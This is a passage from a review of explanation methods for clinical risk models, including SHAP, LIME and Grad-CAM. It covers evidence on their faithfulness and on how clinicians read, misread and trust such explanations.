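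A second model with no interaction would produce the same bars, so a reader could not tell from the chart which model they had. Suppose this model gives a risk of 5% with neither sign, 30% with fever alone, 35% with raised lactate alone and 60% with both. Fever again gets 25 points and lactate 30. Removing the fever lowers this model's output from 60% to 35%, which matches the 25-point bar. In the first model, the output falls from 60% to 15%, a 45-point drop that the bar badly understates.

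Researchers can find interactions by comparing SHAP values across many patients, which a clinician with one patient's chart can't do. Yan, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Data-Driven Design of High-Dimensional Predictive Studies*, did this with a model of falls in 245,614 Scottish patients. They divided patients by age, dementia and other features, and checked whether the attributions of the remaining features differed between the groups. Among low-risk patients, the attributions for stroke and for antipsychotic drugs differed between those under and over 65. They identified 221 possible interactions, and adding these to a simple statistical model improved its ranking of patients slightly, from 0.805 to 0.811 on a measure similar to the AUC.

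The 25 points also don't measure the benefit of treating the fever. Paracetamol would lower the patient's temperature, and the model's output would fall to 15%, but the infection would continue. An attribution describes the model, which may have learned a pattern that isn't causal. With a model trained on Caruana's pneumonia data, a faithful chart for a patient with asthma would show asthma lowering the predicted risk of death, and it would be dangerous to base treatment on that.

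### Inputs that rise and fall together

To leave an input out, SHAP has to fill in some other value for it, and there are two common ways to choose that value. One uses only values from patients who resemble this one on the inputs that are kept. The other draws values from all patients, as if the inputs were unrelated. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP the first way but offer the second as a simplification because it is easier to compute.

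When inputs are correlated, the attributions depend on whether SHAP accounts for the correlation. Suppose a model uses only lactate, and gives a risk of 10% if it is normal and 50% if it is raised. Half the patients have raised lactate, and the same half have low bicarbonate, another blood result. The average risk is 30%, so a patient with both abnormal results is 20 percentage points above average. If SHAP accounts for the correlation, lactate and bicarbonate get 10 points each, since either one is enough to know that the risk is 50%, even though the model never uses bicarbonate. If SHAP ignores the correlation, lactate gets all 20 points, which correctly reflects what the model uses. But the calculation then includes patients who don't exist, with raised lactate and normal bicarbonate. With a real model, the calculation might combine a systolic blood pressure of 98 with a diastolic pressure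 of 105, and the model's output for such a patient could be almost anything.

On a ward, breathing rate and oxygen need often rise together, so the software's settings may partly determine which comes first in the woman's list.

A feature attribution may also depend on chance. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) studied how importance rankings change when developers retrain a model on the same data with a different random seed. If two inputs carry nearly the same information, one model may rely mainly on the first and an equally good model mainly on the second. They gave a computer-checked proof that, under this kind of correlation, no ranking can match the model, stay the same after retraining and put every input in order. They found unstable rankings in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed. Averaging over at least 25 retrained models reduced ranking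 reversals to below 1%, but the averaged ranking shows interchangeable inputs as ties.

These results concern average importance across patients, so they don't measure how often the order of the bars would change for a single patient. But they have the same cause as the variation in individual risks between Riley and colleagues' rebuilt models. When a hospital updates its model, the main reason shown for an alert could change from breathing to oxygen even though the patients are no different.

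### Bars in log-odds

Many SHAP charts divide up the log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) rather than percentage points, because logistic regression and many tree models add up their parts on that scale. For the patient with fever and raised lactate, the log-odds rise from −2.94 to 0.41, with 1.44 of the increase attributed to fever and 1.91 to lactate.

A bar of 1.44 in log-odds multiplies the odds by about 4.2. That raises a 5% risk to 18%, an increase of 13 percentage points, and a 40% risk to 74%, an increase of 34 points. Few clinicians could do this conversion in their heads. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) makes a similar point about LIME, another attribution method. Once LIME's weights refer to log-odds, they no longer correspond to changes in the predicted probability.

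One advantage of log-odds is that a logistic regression, such as the Epic Deterioration Index, has no interactions on this scale unless its developers add them. Without interactions, and if SHAP treats the inputs as unrelated, each input's attribution is its weight multiplied by the difference between the patient's value and the average value. These attributions describe the formula exactly, but hardly anyone uses log-odds at the bedside.

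### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which approximates a complicated model near one case with a simple one. The software makes many altered copies of the case, for example by deleting some words from a text or greying out patches of an image, and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a short weighted sum to the model's outputs, counting copies closer to the original more heavily, and presents the weights in that sum as the explanation.

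Ribeiro and colleagues introduce LIME with a medical example. A model predicts that a patient has flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. They say that a doctor with this list is "much better positioned" to decide whether to trust the prediction, but they illustrated this claim with a drawing and did not test it on doctors.

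Their tests on other data were more convincing. One model distinguished online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that it relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, almost always in the atheism group. A developer who looked only at the accuracy would have missed this.

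LIME can produce a different weighted sum if the user changes the radius that counts as "close" to the case. Ribeiro and colleagues also warn that if the model is highly nonlinear even near the case, there may be no faithful weighted sum. The software can measure how well the sum fits the model, so a display could show that figure and warn when the fit is poor.

### Heat maps

Grad-CAM, introduced in a 2016 paper of the same name, is a common way to make heat maps for medical images. A convolutional network reduces the image to a coarse grid. Each cell holds many numbers, one for each visual pattern. Grad-CAM calculates how strongly each pattern affects the score for a finding such as pneumonia. In each cell, it weights the numbers by these effects, adds them up, and keeps only the positive totals. It then stretches the grid back over the image.

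The result is blurry. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained a chest X-ray network on images 320 pixels wide for *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* The grid had ten cells on each side and 1,024 patterns, so each cell covers about 32 by 32 pixels, and the 1,024 patterns are reduced to a single colour.

A heat map shows which region of an image raised the score, but not what was in that region or why it mattered. A warm patch over the lower right lung is equally consistent with a model that detects pneumonia and one that responds to fluid, a drain or the texture that one hospital's scanner leaves in that part of the image. A patch over the corner of the film is more informative, because nothing there could be a sign of pneumonia. Heat maps are therefore better at exposing crude mistakes than at confirming that a model has found the right thing.

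For one common type of network, the heat map gives no independent check on the model's score. Chapagai and colleagues point out that the full map, before Grad-CAM removes the negative values, adds up to the score apart from a constant, so it shows the same evidence spread over the image. When the model is confidently wrong, some part of the image still contributed strongly to the score for the finding, and the map will usually show that part in the chest.

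### Testing whether heat maps are faithful

Researchers have no list of the true reasons for a neural network's output to check an attribution against, so they test faithfulness indirectly. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that a map that describes a model should change when the model does. In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, erasing what it had learned. In the other, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network to memorise the wrong labels.

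Maps from Grad-CAM and from plain gradients, which measure how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the output, changed substantially in both tests. Maps from Guided Backprop, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values along the way, hardly changed when the weights were randomised. They still traced the outlines of the object, much like an edge detector, a simple filter with no trained model. With some other methods, the numbers changed but a person could still make out a bird in the map after much of the network had been randomised, so someone judging by eye could easily have mistaken the map for a real explanation.

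*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes part of this, reporting that the results depend on the images and the task. Guided Backprop passed a modified version of the test when pictures contained several objects and only one determined the label. Failing the original test is therefore weaker evidence against a method than it first seemed. Passing shows only that a map depends on the model in some way.

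Researchers have also compared the maps with radiologists' markings. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), Saporta, Gui and colleagues tested seven methods on ten chest findings. All seven located the findings less accurately than radiologists did, as Ridley reported in *Solving the 'black box'*. Grad-CAM's maps fell furthest short of the radiologists on findings that were small or had complex shapes, and were more accurate when the model's confidence was higher.

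This benchmark measures plausibility. When a map misses the collapsed lung, the map may be misrepresenting the model, or it may be accurately showing that the model relies on something else, such as a chest drain, which is a good clue that a patient has a collapsed lung. Either problem makes the map less useful to a clinician who wants to confirm a finding, but the two require different repairs from a developer.

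Chapagai and colleagues asked in November 2026 whether a heat map can show that a particular prediction is wrong. They trained two kinds of network, DenseNet-121 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16, on X-rays from one US hospital. They then tested the networks at that hospital, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi, on 303,768 decisions each. Between 47% and 66% of the findings that the networks flagged were false.

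The hottest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the radiologists' outline for 57.5% of findings with the DenseNet and 38.1% with the transformer. For other radiologists who marked the same images, the figure was 88.8%. The maps did well on an enlarged heart, which is big and always in the same place, but in the Hanoi images their hottest point almost never fell on thickening of the lung's lining.

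To test whether the maps could reveal errors, the researchers measured how strongly each map was concentrated on the chest. At the training hospital and at Stanford, this measure separated correct flags from false ones about as well as chance, with AUCs between 0.48 and 0.54. The model's confidence did better, though not well, at 0.61 to 0.66. In Hanoi the DenseNet's maps were somewhat informative, with an AUC of 0.62, but confidence still did better at 0.69. Adding the map measure to a confidence-based detector tuned at the training hospital never improved it by more than 0.011, and in Hanoi it made the DenseNet's detector worse. LIME and SHAP maps, computed for a subset of the images, gave similar results.

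This is good evidence against using the location of the highlighted area on a heat map as an automatic alarm. It is weaker evidence about radiologists, because none took part in the test and they would look for much more than whether the highlighted area is on the chest.

### When two methods disagree

Attribution methods often give different reasons for the same prediction, as might be expected given the number of choices involved. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 84% said they ran into such disagreements in their everyday work. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) notes that these data scientists had little basis for deciding which explanation to believe. It proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree more often. This would make displays more consistent,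 but two methods can agree and still both be unfaithful to the model.

Methods can also disagree when none of them is faulty. The fever shares of 0, 25 and 45 points differ because they come from different comparisons, and each is correct for its own comparison. But a display usually shows one set of bars without identifying the comparison used.

Some of the answers are still very misleading. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes a small model with two inputs, A and B. When A is on, the output is 1. When A is off, the output is 1.5 if B is on and −0.5 if B is off. When both are on, SHAP gives A a share of 0 and B a share of 0.25, even though switching A off would change the output to 1.5 and switching B off would leave it at 1.

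A gets a score of zero because its two contributions cancel. Setting A to its actual value raises the average output by 0.25 if B is unknown and lowers it by 0.25 if B is known. The zero is defensible, because SHAP divides up the difference from the average and A's net contribution to that difference is zero. But a doctor who sees a bar of zero will almost certainly conclude that the input didn't matter. Létoffé and colleagues propose corrected scores based on which inputs logically guarantee the prediction when held fixed.

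### What the impossibility theorem proves

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) showed how general this problem is. They asked whether a user can tell from an attribution how changing one input would affect the model's output, such as whether a higher value would raise the risk or change the output at all.

Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the shares add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline average. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input gets the share it would get from its own function alone. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, a method often used with neural networks.

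The theorem also makes two assumptions. The first is that the input can vary continuously in a range around the patient's value and that the baseline includes some values outside the small neighbourhood the user is asking about. The second is that the model comes from a family flexible enough to behave in any chosen way near the patient and to follow a simple bent line further away. Moderately large neural networks are flexible enough, but a plain linear model is not.

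Under these assumptions, a model can produce any given SHAP share for a feature, however it behaves near the patient. For example, lactate could receive the same share in a model where risk rises with lactate near the patient and in one where risk falls. This is possible because the model can be adjusted far from the patient, where the baseline patients are, to produce the required share without changing its behavior near the patient. Across all possible models, the sensitivity and specificity of any rule for reading the attribution therefore add up to no more than 1, which a person could achieve by guessing without the attribution.

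The two fever models with identical bars are a small example of this. The theorem is about the worst case, so it doesn't prove that every SHAP chart is useless. SHAP may be much more reliable on the models that hospitals train than on the ones in the proof.

Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also ran experiments, with ten neural networks for each of eight standard datasets. Five were tables on subjects such as wine and credit applications, and three were sets of small images. In almost every test, SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing at whether raising an input would raise the output, or whether changing it would affect the output. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tables, because they use only the model's behaviour near the case. No method was reliable on the images. None of the datasets involved predicting a patient's risk, so it is still uncertain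 how large the problem is for ward models.

The mistake they describe does occur in medical research. They cite a 2021 study of eligibility rules for cancer trials that interpreted Shapley values near zero as meaning that a rule had no effect on the trial's result. The theorem shows that a value near zero doesn't imply this.

Their alternative is to change the input and run the model again. Checking ten inputs thoroughly could take about 20,000 runs, but a nurse usually has a much narrower question. If she suspects that 26 breaths a minute should have been 16, software could rerun the model once with 16 and show her the new risk, which she can't get from the breathing-rate bar.

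### The "false hope" argument

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021) that explanations like feature attributions cannot justify a decision about an individual patient. Part of their case is that a heat map shows which area of an image influenced the model's output, but not what in that area the model used. If the map covers part of the chest, the doctor still has to guess whether the model used a shadow in the lung, the outline of the heart or some texture that no radiologist would consider. People tend to guess that the model used what they would have used, so a map in a sensible place makes them more confident without giving them a good reason to be.

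They also point out that the explanation is an approximation and can be wrong even when the prediction is right, so a hospital that can't be sure of the model can't be sure of the explanation either. They would rather have the model tested thoroughly on many patients, much as doctors accept drugs whose mechanisms nobody fully understands because trials have shown that they work. They do find explanations useful for developing and auditing models, where people look for patterns over many cases.

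Others are more hopeful about explanations. Chapagai and colleagues note that international guidance on trustworthy AI in health care lists explainability among its six principles. Explanations can also expose a bad model, as with the text model found to rely on "Posting" and "Host". Ghassemi and her colleagues accept that use, and the main disagreement is about using explanations at the bedside.

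The best reply is probably that testing a model on thousands of patients can't reveal a typing error in this patient's record. If breathing rate tops the list of attributions, the nurse has a reason to count the breaths again, and even a rough attribution might be good enough for that. This modest benefit depends on the nurse treating the list as a set of things to check. If she treats it as proof that the 32% risk score is sound, the argument made by Ghassemi and her colleagues fully applies.

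### Experts misread the charts too

These problems also affect people with technical training. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur et al., 2020) observed 11 data scientists using two explanation tools, one of which was SHAP, and surveyed another 197. Few of them could accurately describe what the charts showed, and many trusted the tools too much. A nurse with a few seconds and no training in log-odds is unlikely to do better, and a short course on SHAP may not be enough to fix this.

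### Two reasons for one alert

In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) showed clinicians the disagreement problem. They interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units in 2024. The clinicians saw a prototype that predicts up to eight hours ahead when a patient's vital signs will set off the hospital's early-warning system. Beside each alert, it listed the three main factors according to each of two explanation methods.

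The alerts were correct for both patients. For one patient, the top factor from Method 1 was the vital sign that later set off the alarm, but the factors from Method 2 did not include it. For the other, both methods included the right vital sign but ranked it differently.

The disagreement did not greatly concern the clinicians, as long as the alert was accurate. Six of the 14 said in some form that an accurate prediction matters more than an accurate explanation. A senior nurse said she would take an alert seriously "even if the explanation's not that great", because it was up to the staff to find out what was wrong. A senior doctor compared the two lists to different pieces of evidence that lead to the same conclusion.

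This attitude is sensible when an alert is only a prompt to go and check on the patient. The nurse will check breathing, blood pressure and oxygen whichever is listed first, and she will learn more from the patient than from either method. It also makes sense to care most about accuracy, since a hospital can measure how often its alerts are right more easily than whether its explanations are.

The disagreement is more worrying if the list affects what she does next. One list might point to breathing and the other to blood pressure, and if she is in a hurry, they could lead her to different first treatments. In a real hospital she would also see only one of the lists and would not know that another method gave a different one.

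Twelve of the 14 clinicians also said they trusted a system more when it matched their own thinking, which means they were judging it by plausibility. If clinicians accept the reasons that fit their view and dismiss those that don't, the explanation will make them more confident but rarely change their minds. A few said a plausible but unexpected reason would make them reconsider, which is how an explanation should help.

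The researchers counted a factor as correct if it matched the vital sign that eventually set off the alarm, but even this standard is questionable. A model that predicts hours ahead could have used a rising heart rate to predict a later fall in blood pressure. The method that listed heart rate would then be faithful to the model, but it would look wrong to everyone in the study. Every alert was correct, so the interviews can't show how these clinicians would react to two different explanations of a false alarm.

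## How do clinicians read these explanations, and what do they say is missing?

A nurse can look at the three factors under the woman's 32%, feel that she understands them, and still misread the first as the cause of the woman's illness. To detect this mistake, a researcher would have to ask her what the list means and check her answer. Most researchers have instead asked clinicians how well they understand an explanation, whether they like it and what else they would want to know. The answers are much better evidence of what clinicians need than of whether they read the charts correctly.

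### Early requests

In 2019, Tonekaboni and colleagues interviewed ten clinicians, all already familiar with some AI tools, about the explanations they wanted. *Clinicians' Voice* (2024) describes these interviews alongside two other studies in which practitioners asked mostly about the tool as a whole. Pathologists interviewed by Cai and colleagues, also in 2019, wanted to know what data a tool had learned from and how conservative or liberal its decisions were. Practitioners in a 2023 study by Naiseh and colleagues also asked about the data and how recently the developers had trained the model. They worried that the tool would add to their workload and wanted more guidance on interpreting its explanations.

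Clinicians can't answer any of these questions from a feature attribution, because it describes a single prediction. A list of factors under the 32% would look the same whether the developers had trained the model last year or ten years ago.

Diprose and colleagues (2020) showed a larger group of 170 physicians the output of a risk calculator with and without explanations, and most preferred to have an explanation. But the physicians rated their own understanding, and a physician who has misread a chart can still rate their understanding highly.

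### Fifteen heart specialists and three explanations

In 2026, Haas and colleagues published some of the most detailed interviews on this question. They spoke to 12 cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist. Eight of the 15 had never used AI at work. Everyone saw the same patient case, in which a random forest had estimated the risk of worsening heart failure from seven blood values. The interviewers showed three explanations of that estimate, in varying order, and briefly described how to read each one.

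The SHAP chart had a bar for each blood value. The second explanation was a table of counterfactuals, small changes to the inputs that would have changed the prediction. It listed three alternative sets of blood values and the risk for each. The third, from the Anchors method, was a rule that two blood values past certain cut-offs put the patient in the 67% to 100% risk band.

One cardiologist said, "I have to admit, I don't know what a SHAP value is." Seven of the 15 were unclear about some part of the chart, such as its axis labels or units. A short explanation cleared this up, and most then called the chart intuitive. Fourteen said it helped them understand the prediction. They liked the colours and the speed, and one said that a bar chart is better than text in everyday practice.

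The clinicians also said what was missing. A nurse wanted normal ranges, since the bar for potassium shows how far potassium moved the score but not whether the patient's potassium is normal. A cardiologist pointed out that for several blood values a steep rise matters more than any single result. Another said that a risk of 83% meant little without the starting value, but that a tenfold increase would be a reason to phone the patient immediately. The prototype could not have shown these changes, because Haas and colleagues had only separate blood tests with no record of change over time.

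The clearest misreading was of the counterfactual table. Six people took its three rows for blood results from three dates, an easy mistake for anyone used to laboratory tables laid out that way. Once they understood the rows, some found them useful for thinking through what might lower the risk, and others objected to the scenarios. One scenario had a lower NT-proBNP, a blood marker that rises when the heart is under strain, which the internist said doctors can't influence directly. Another had a higher haemoglobin, and a cardiologist feared that someone might order a blood transfusion, which would be the wrong step. The same cardiologist dismissed a scenario with a sodium of 155 as "incompatible with life", which is an overstatement, though nobody would aim for such a value.

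Ten people found the Anchors rule too simple. The internist already knew that the two blood values mattered and said, "I don't need the AI to restate it." One cardiologist complained that the range from 67% to 100% was too wide to show which of two patients to see first.

### Does finding a chart intuitive mean reading it correctly?

When interviewers asked what the SHAP chart conveyed about the accuracy of the prediction, nine of the 15 participants answered favourably, but the chart contains almost no information about accuracy. It shows how much each input contributed to the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. An implausible input at the top of the chart would be a warning sign, but all seven inputs were blood values that a cardiologist would expect to see.

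One cardiologist planned to consider the chart when deciding doses, and to look into problems such as anaemia or iron deficiency. Checking for anaemia is sensible in heart failure anyway, but the haemoglobin bar doesn't show whether treating it would help the patient. The participants were warier of inferring a treatment benefit from the counterfactual table, perhaps because a row that shows haemoglobin going up looks more like a recommendation than a bar does.

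Ten participants said the chart agreed with their own view of the case. One said they would have guessed "at first glance" that NT-proBNP was most important. A doctor could recognise this agreement without knowing what the bar's length measures. Haas and colleagues noticed that few people asked in detail what SHAP values mean, and concluded that long technical instruction may be unnecessary. But perhaps people didn't ask because they thought they already knew.

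In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (2024), Rago, Palfi and colleagues tested what people had understood. They used QCancer, a regression formula that estimates a patient's risk of cancer from symptoms and risk factors. An earlier team had suspected that British general practitioners struggled to understand a chart of the formula's weights. Rago and colleagues recruited 94 members of the public and 69 UK medical students, and showed them invented patients at risk of stomach or gullet cancer.

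One of these patients, Joyce Acorn, is a 65-year-old heavy smoker with indigestion, a poor appetite and trouble swallowing. Her risk is 31.9%. Participants saw explanations from two methods, SHAP and Occlusion-1. Occlusion-1, the simpler method, changes one input to the value for a healthy 40-year-old, keeps the other inputs the same, and measures how much the risk falls. The SHAP results were shown as a chart. Some participants saw the Occlusion-1 results as a bar chart and others as a list of sentences.

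For Joyce, Occlusion-1 attributes 30.8 percentage points to trouble swallowing, 28.7 to her age, 22.1 to indigestion, 17.7 to smoking and 11.3 to appetite, and subtracts 2.2 for her weight. These add up to about 108 points, but her risk is 31.9%. The total can exceed her risk because the inputs multiply one another's effects, so it is a mistake to read the figures as shares of that risk. Without the trouble swallowing, her risk would be about 1%, and at the age of 40 it would be about 3%.

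After each explanation, participants chose the best of four descriptions of what a percentage in it meant, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Converted from odds, the results for a typical participant were:

| | Public | Medical students |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the right description of SHAP | 32% | 24% |
| Chose the right description of Occlusion-1 | 24% | 39% |

Only the students' 39% was reliably better than guessing, and the difference between the two methods was not statistically significant in either group. These results are poor, given that every display came with a short text explaining what the percentages meant. Most people could read the chart well enough to identify the most important input; 72% of the public and 86% of the students named it correctly at least three times out of four.

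The test was probably too strict about SHAP. One of the answers counted as wrong was "the portion of the predicted risk associated with the feature", which is nearly right for SHAP. SHAP values add up to the difference between the patient's risk and the baseline, and the baseline here, a healthy 40-year-old's risk of this cancer, is close to zero. The same answer is clearly wrong for Occlusion-1, as Joyce's 108 points show, and most people failed the Occlusion-1 question too.

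Participants also rated their own understanding from 0 to 10. For the SHAP chart, the average was 5.6 among the public and 6.2 among the students, slightly above the middle of the scale, even though participants were close to guessing about what the numbers meant. The written version of Occlusion-1 averaged 6.6 among the public and 6.7 among the students, significantly higher than the SHAP chart. When both methods appeared as charts, the difference was not significant in either group, so Rago and colleagues suspect that people were responding to the format more than to the content. There is good evidence for this among the public, who also rated the written version of Occlusion-1 above a chart of the same results, but the students rated those two formats about equally.

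Tests like this are rare, and none of the participants in this one was a practising clinician. The other studies of clinicians described here relied on ratings and comments. Many developers do not ask clinicians. Haas and colleagues cite a review of 213 studies of AI for heart disease. Almost half of those studies did not evaluate their explanations, and only 11% used feedback from health professionals.

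### Easy to read, but hard to see the limits

Clinicians' own reports also show a gap between reading a chart and understanding a model. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2022) tested CORONET, a tool for deciding whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19. Its random forest gives each patient a score from 0 to 3, and the tool recommends admission above 1. Twenty-three doctors, nurses and other professionals decided whether to admit ten invented patients. For the first five, they saw only the score and the recommendation. For the other five, they also saw a SHAP chart and a plot of earlier patients' scores and outcomes, which showed that the tool was sometimes wrong.

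Eighteen of the 23 participants found the SHAP chart easy to interpret. But only about a quarter felt they understood when and why the tool makes wrong recommendations better than they had before seeing any explanations. Thirteen rated their understanding the same, and four rated it lower. Everyone saw the cases in the same order, so practice or boredom may have affected the second set of ratings.

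CORONET considers only how severe a patient's COVID-19 is, which is a serious limitation because a cancer patient may need a hospital bed for another reason, such as kidney trouble after chemotherapy. The tool's SHAP chart can't reveal this limitation because it shows bars only for the model's inputs. To notice what is missing, a clinician needs to know the disease and have some idea of what the tool was for.

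Before presenting the cases, Wysocki and colleagues asked participants what they expected from such a tool. Twenty of the 23 wanted to know which features contributed to a recommendation, and 22 wanted to know how uncertain it was. Ten strongly agreed that they wanted to know the uncertainty, more than for any other item in the survey, although the difference between uncertainty and features was not statistically significant. Participants cared much less about the mathematics behind the model. CORONET, like most tools, did not show how uncertain its recommendations were.

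Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025), in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, compared three explanations in a study of ten experienced clinicians at a hospital in Pavia, Italy. After watching a training video, the clinicians judged whether COVID-19 patients needed a hospital bed or could go home. They saw a prediction from a gradient boosting model, which combines many small decision trees. A SHAP chart and a small decision tree from a method called AraucanaXAI each explained that prediction. The clinicians also saw a prediction from a Bayesian network, a readable model that links the inputs and the outcome in a diagram of probabilities.

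Each clinician rated all three explanations for ten real patients. SHAP got the highest ratings both for being understandable and for helping with the decision, and the network got the lowest. Clinicians who found an explanation understandable usually also said it helped them decide.

But the researchers had chosen the cases so that the model was wrong in half of them, and the clinicians still agreed with its predictions 86% of the time on average. Even if they accepted every correct prediction, they must have accepted at least 3.6 of the five wrong ones on average, despite giving high ratings for understanding.

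This is weaker evidence against the explanations than it looks. Bergomi and colleagues did not include a group that saw predictions without explanations, so the clinicians might have agreed just as often without the charts. The study also counted a prediction as wrong if it differed from what the hospital had done during the pandemic. Two clinicians who thought aloud found the wrongly predicted cases much harder, and some of those patients were probably borderline, so either decision would have been reasonable. The clinicians gave their verdict only after seeing all three explanations, so the 86% doesn't show how useful any one of them was.

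### The explanation a clinician would give

A doctor explaining why the woman on the ward is in danger might say that the infection has filled part of her lung, so less oxygen reaches her blood. She has been breathing faster since last night to make up for it, and she is getting tired. If more oxygen doesn't help within the hour, she should go to intensive care. The facts overlap with the three factors on the screen, but the doctor has linked them by cause and effect, put them in order and added a plan.

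The heart specialists' requests for trends fit this pattern, and so do their complaints about values that nobody can treat. Mingels and Penders (2026) found a similar pattern when they reanalysed 2024 interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians mainly wanted to know how to use an output and act on it within their existing routines, while the AI experts focused on technical characteristics and performance figures. Clinicians valued tools that gave them new insights relevant to the situation, which may be why the internist had so little use for a rule about two familiar blood values. The clinicians also tried systems out themselves to learn how they behaved, and said they had little legal or organisational support when an output was uncertain or wrong.

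A study reported in November 2026 asked physicians and patient proxies (people standing in for patients) about explanations for a diagnosis. According to the news report *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), both groups valued causal and mechanistic explanations, which describe what produced the illness and how. The proxies were significantly more satisfied than physicians with counterfactual explanations. A counterfactual for the woman on the ward might say that her risk would have been 12% with a normal breathing rate (an invented figure). Patients may like the suggestion that something could have been different. Physicians are more likely to see that nobody can simply set a breathing rate to normal, which is similar to the cardiologists' objection to raising haemoglobin.

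Clinicians do sometimes explain diagnoses with lists, though. In *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025), participants wrote their own explanations of diagnoses, and a list of the patient's symptoms was the third most frequent pattern. Some added that the patient was a typical case of the disease. Participants also often argued by ruling out other diagnoses. Yet the experts gave low scores to the system's explanations that ruled out alternatives, and they rated lists of symptoms only somewhat better. So doctors won't necessarily like explanations that take the same form as their own. The experts wanted to know how good both the prediction and the explanation were, and without that information some doubted that they could trust the explanations enough to use them.

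Much of what clinicians ask for cannot come from an attribution at all, however well someone draws the chart:

| What clinicians asked for | Where it would have to come from |
|---|---|
| Normal ranges and earlier results | Laboratory references and the patient's record |
| How uncertain the prediction is | Further calculations with the model |
| What data the model learned from, and when | The developer |
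| The mechanism of the illness | Medical knowledge |
| What to do next | Evidence about treatments, and local practice |

Normal ranges and earlier results are easy to add because they are facts about the patient that the hospital already has. Adding a mechanism is riskier because an account that is plausible, and perhaps medically correct, may not describe how the model reached its score. The doctor's account of the woman who is tiring explains her illness, but the model may have reached 32% partly from the time of day or from how often nurses recorded her vital signs.

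### Who wants an explanation, and when

In the Pavia study, doctors' preferred explanation seemed to depend on their specialty. The infectious disease doctors chose SHAP as the most suitable explanation in 72% of their cases. The emergency doctors chose it in 44% of theirs and the decision tree in 36%. The emergency doctor who thought aloud said that the tree resembled the mental flowcharts emergency doctors use. The infectious disease doctor who thought aloud was more bothered by not being able to meet the patient. Both doctors spent about 17 seconds on a SHAP chart and more than 30 seconds on a tree, and they often skipped the Bayesian network.

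There were only five doctors in each specialty, so one person's taste could account for much of the gap. Ratings of SHAP and the tree did not differ significantly between the specialties. When two clinicians rated the same cases, they agreed poorly about how understandable or helpful the explanations were, which suggests that personal preference matters at least as much as training. The heart specialists also differed among themselves, with two ranking the unpopular Anchors rule first.

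A senior nurse in the intensive care interviews by Rahman and colleagues said that junior staff need explanations most, and the experts who judged the argument-style explanations suggested giving less experienced doctors more detail. In the CORONET study, people who knew less about managing these patients tended to find the tool more helpful, but this was already true when they saw only the score. After the explanations were added, 12 of the 23 participants said the tool helped them more with cases they were unsure about, while about a fifth said it helped them less.

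We can't tell from these studies whether the tool helps junior staff by teaching them something or whether they accept what it shows because they can't judge it. Seniority isn't reliable protection either. In Pavia, agreement with the model tended to rise with years of experience, and the three clinicians who said they were familiar with AI agreed least, at 70% to 80%. With ten people this could easily be chance, but it is some reason to think that knowing about AI and knowing about medicine protect against different mistakes.

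The same clinician may also want different explanations for different tasks. One cardiologist found a chart more useful in heart failure but could imagine using the short Anchors rule in an unfamiliar specialty, where it would at least show which values the model considers. Another could imagine including the rule in a discharge letter to a general practitioner. A children's nurse told Rahman and colleagues that an alert about which bed a patient will need requires less explanation than a diagnosis of pneumonia, which staff might confuse with chronic lung disease.

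Some clinicians would look at an explanation only when they disagreed with the score. In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a 2026 study of HIV care, one clinician said they might click to see the reasons if the tool classed a patient as high risk and they thought the risk was moderate or low. They said they probably wouldn't if the score matched their own feeling about the patient.

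That saves time and focuses effort on disagreements, but it misses cases where the clinician and the model make the same mistake. Suppose the nurse has read the mistyped breathing rate of 26 in the chart and already thinks the woman is getting worse. The 32% fits her impression, so she has no reason to open the list of factors, where seeing the 26 at the top might have prompted her to count the breaths again.

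## Do explanations change how far clinicians trust and follow a model?

How much a nurse says she trusts the 32% may not match how far she follows it. *Describe or Direct?* (2026), a study of staff rosters in medical imaging, uses a common definition of trust as an attitude, roughly the belief that something will help you reach your goals when the outcome is uncertain and you could be hurt. Several experiments have measured both trust and how far people follow the model, and explanations often changed one without the other.

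### Measuring how far people move

Suppose a doctor puts a patient's chance of survival at 40%, a model then says 60%, and the doctor settles on 50%. The doctor has moved half the distance to the model's figure, so the weight of advice is 0.5:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate) = (50 − 40) ÷ (60 − 40) = 0.5

Weight of advice measures how far people move from their first estimate toward the advice they receive. If a doctor estimates a patient's risk at 40% and the model then gives 60%, the doctor scores 0 for staying at 40% and 1 for switching to 60%. The measure comes from research on how people use advice from one another, where the average is about 0.3.

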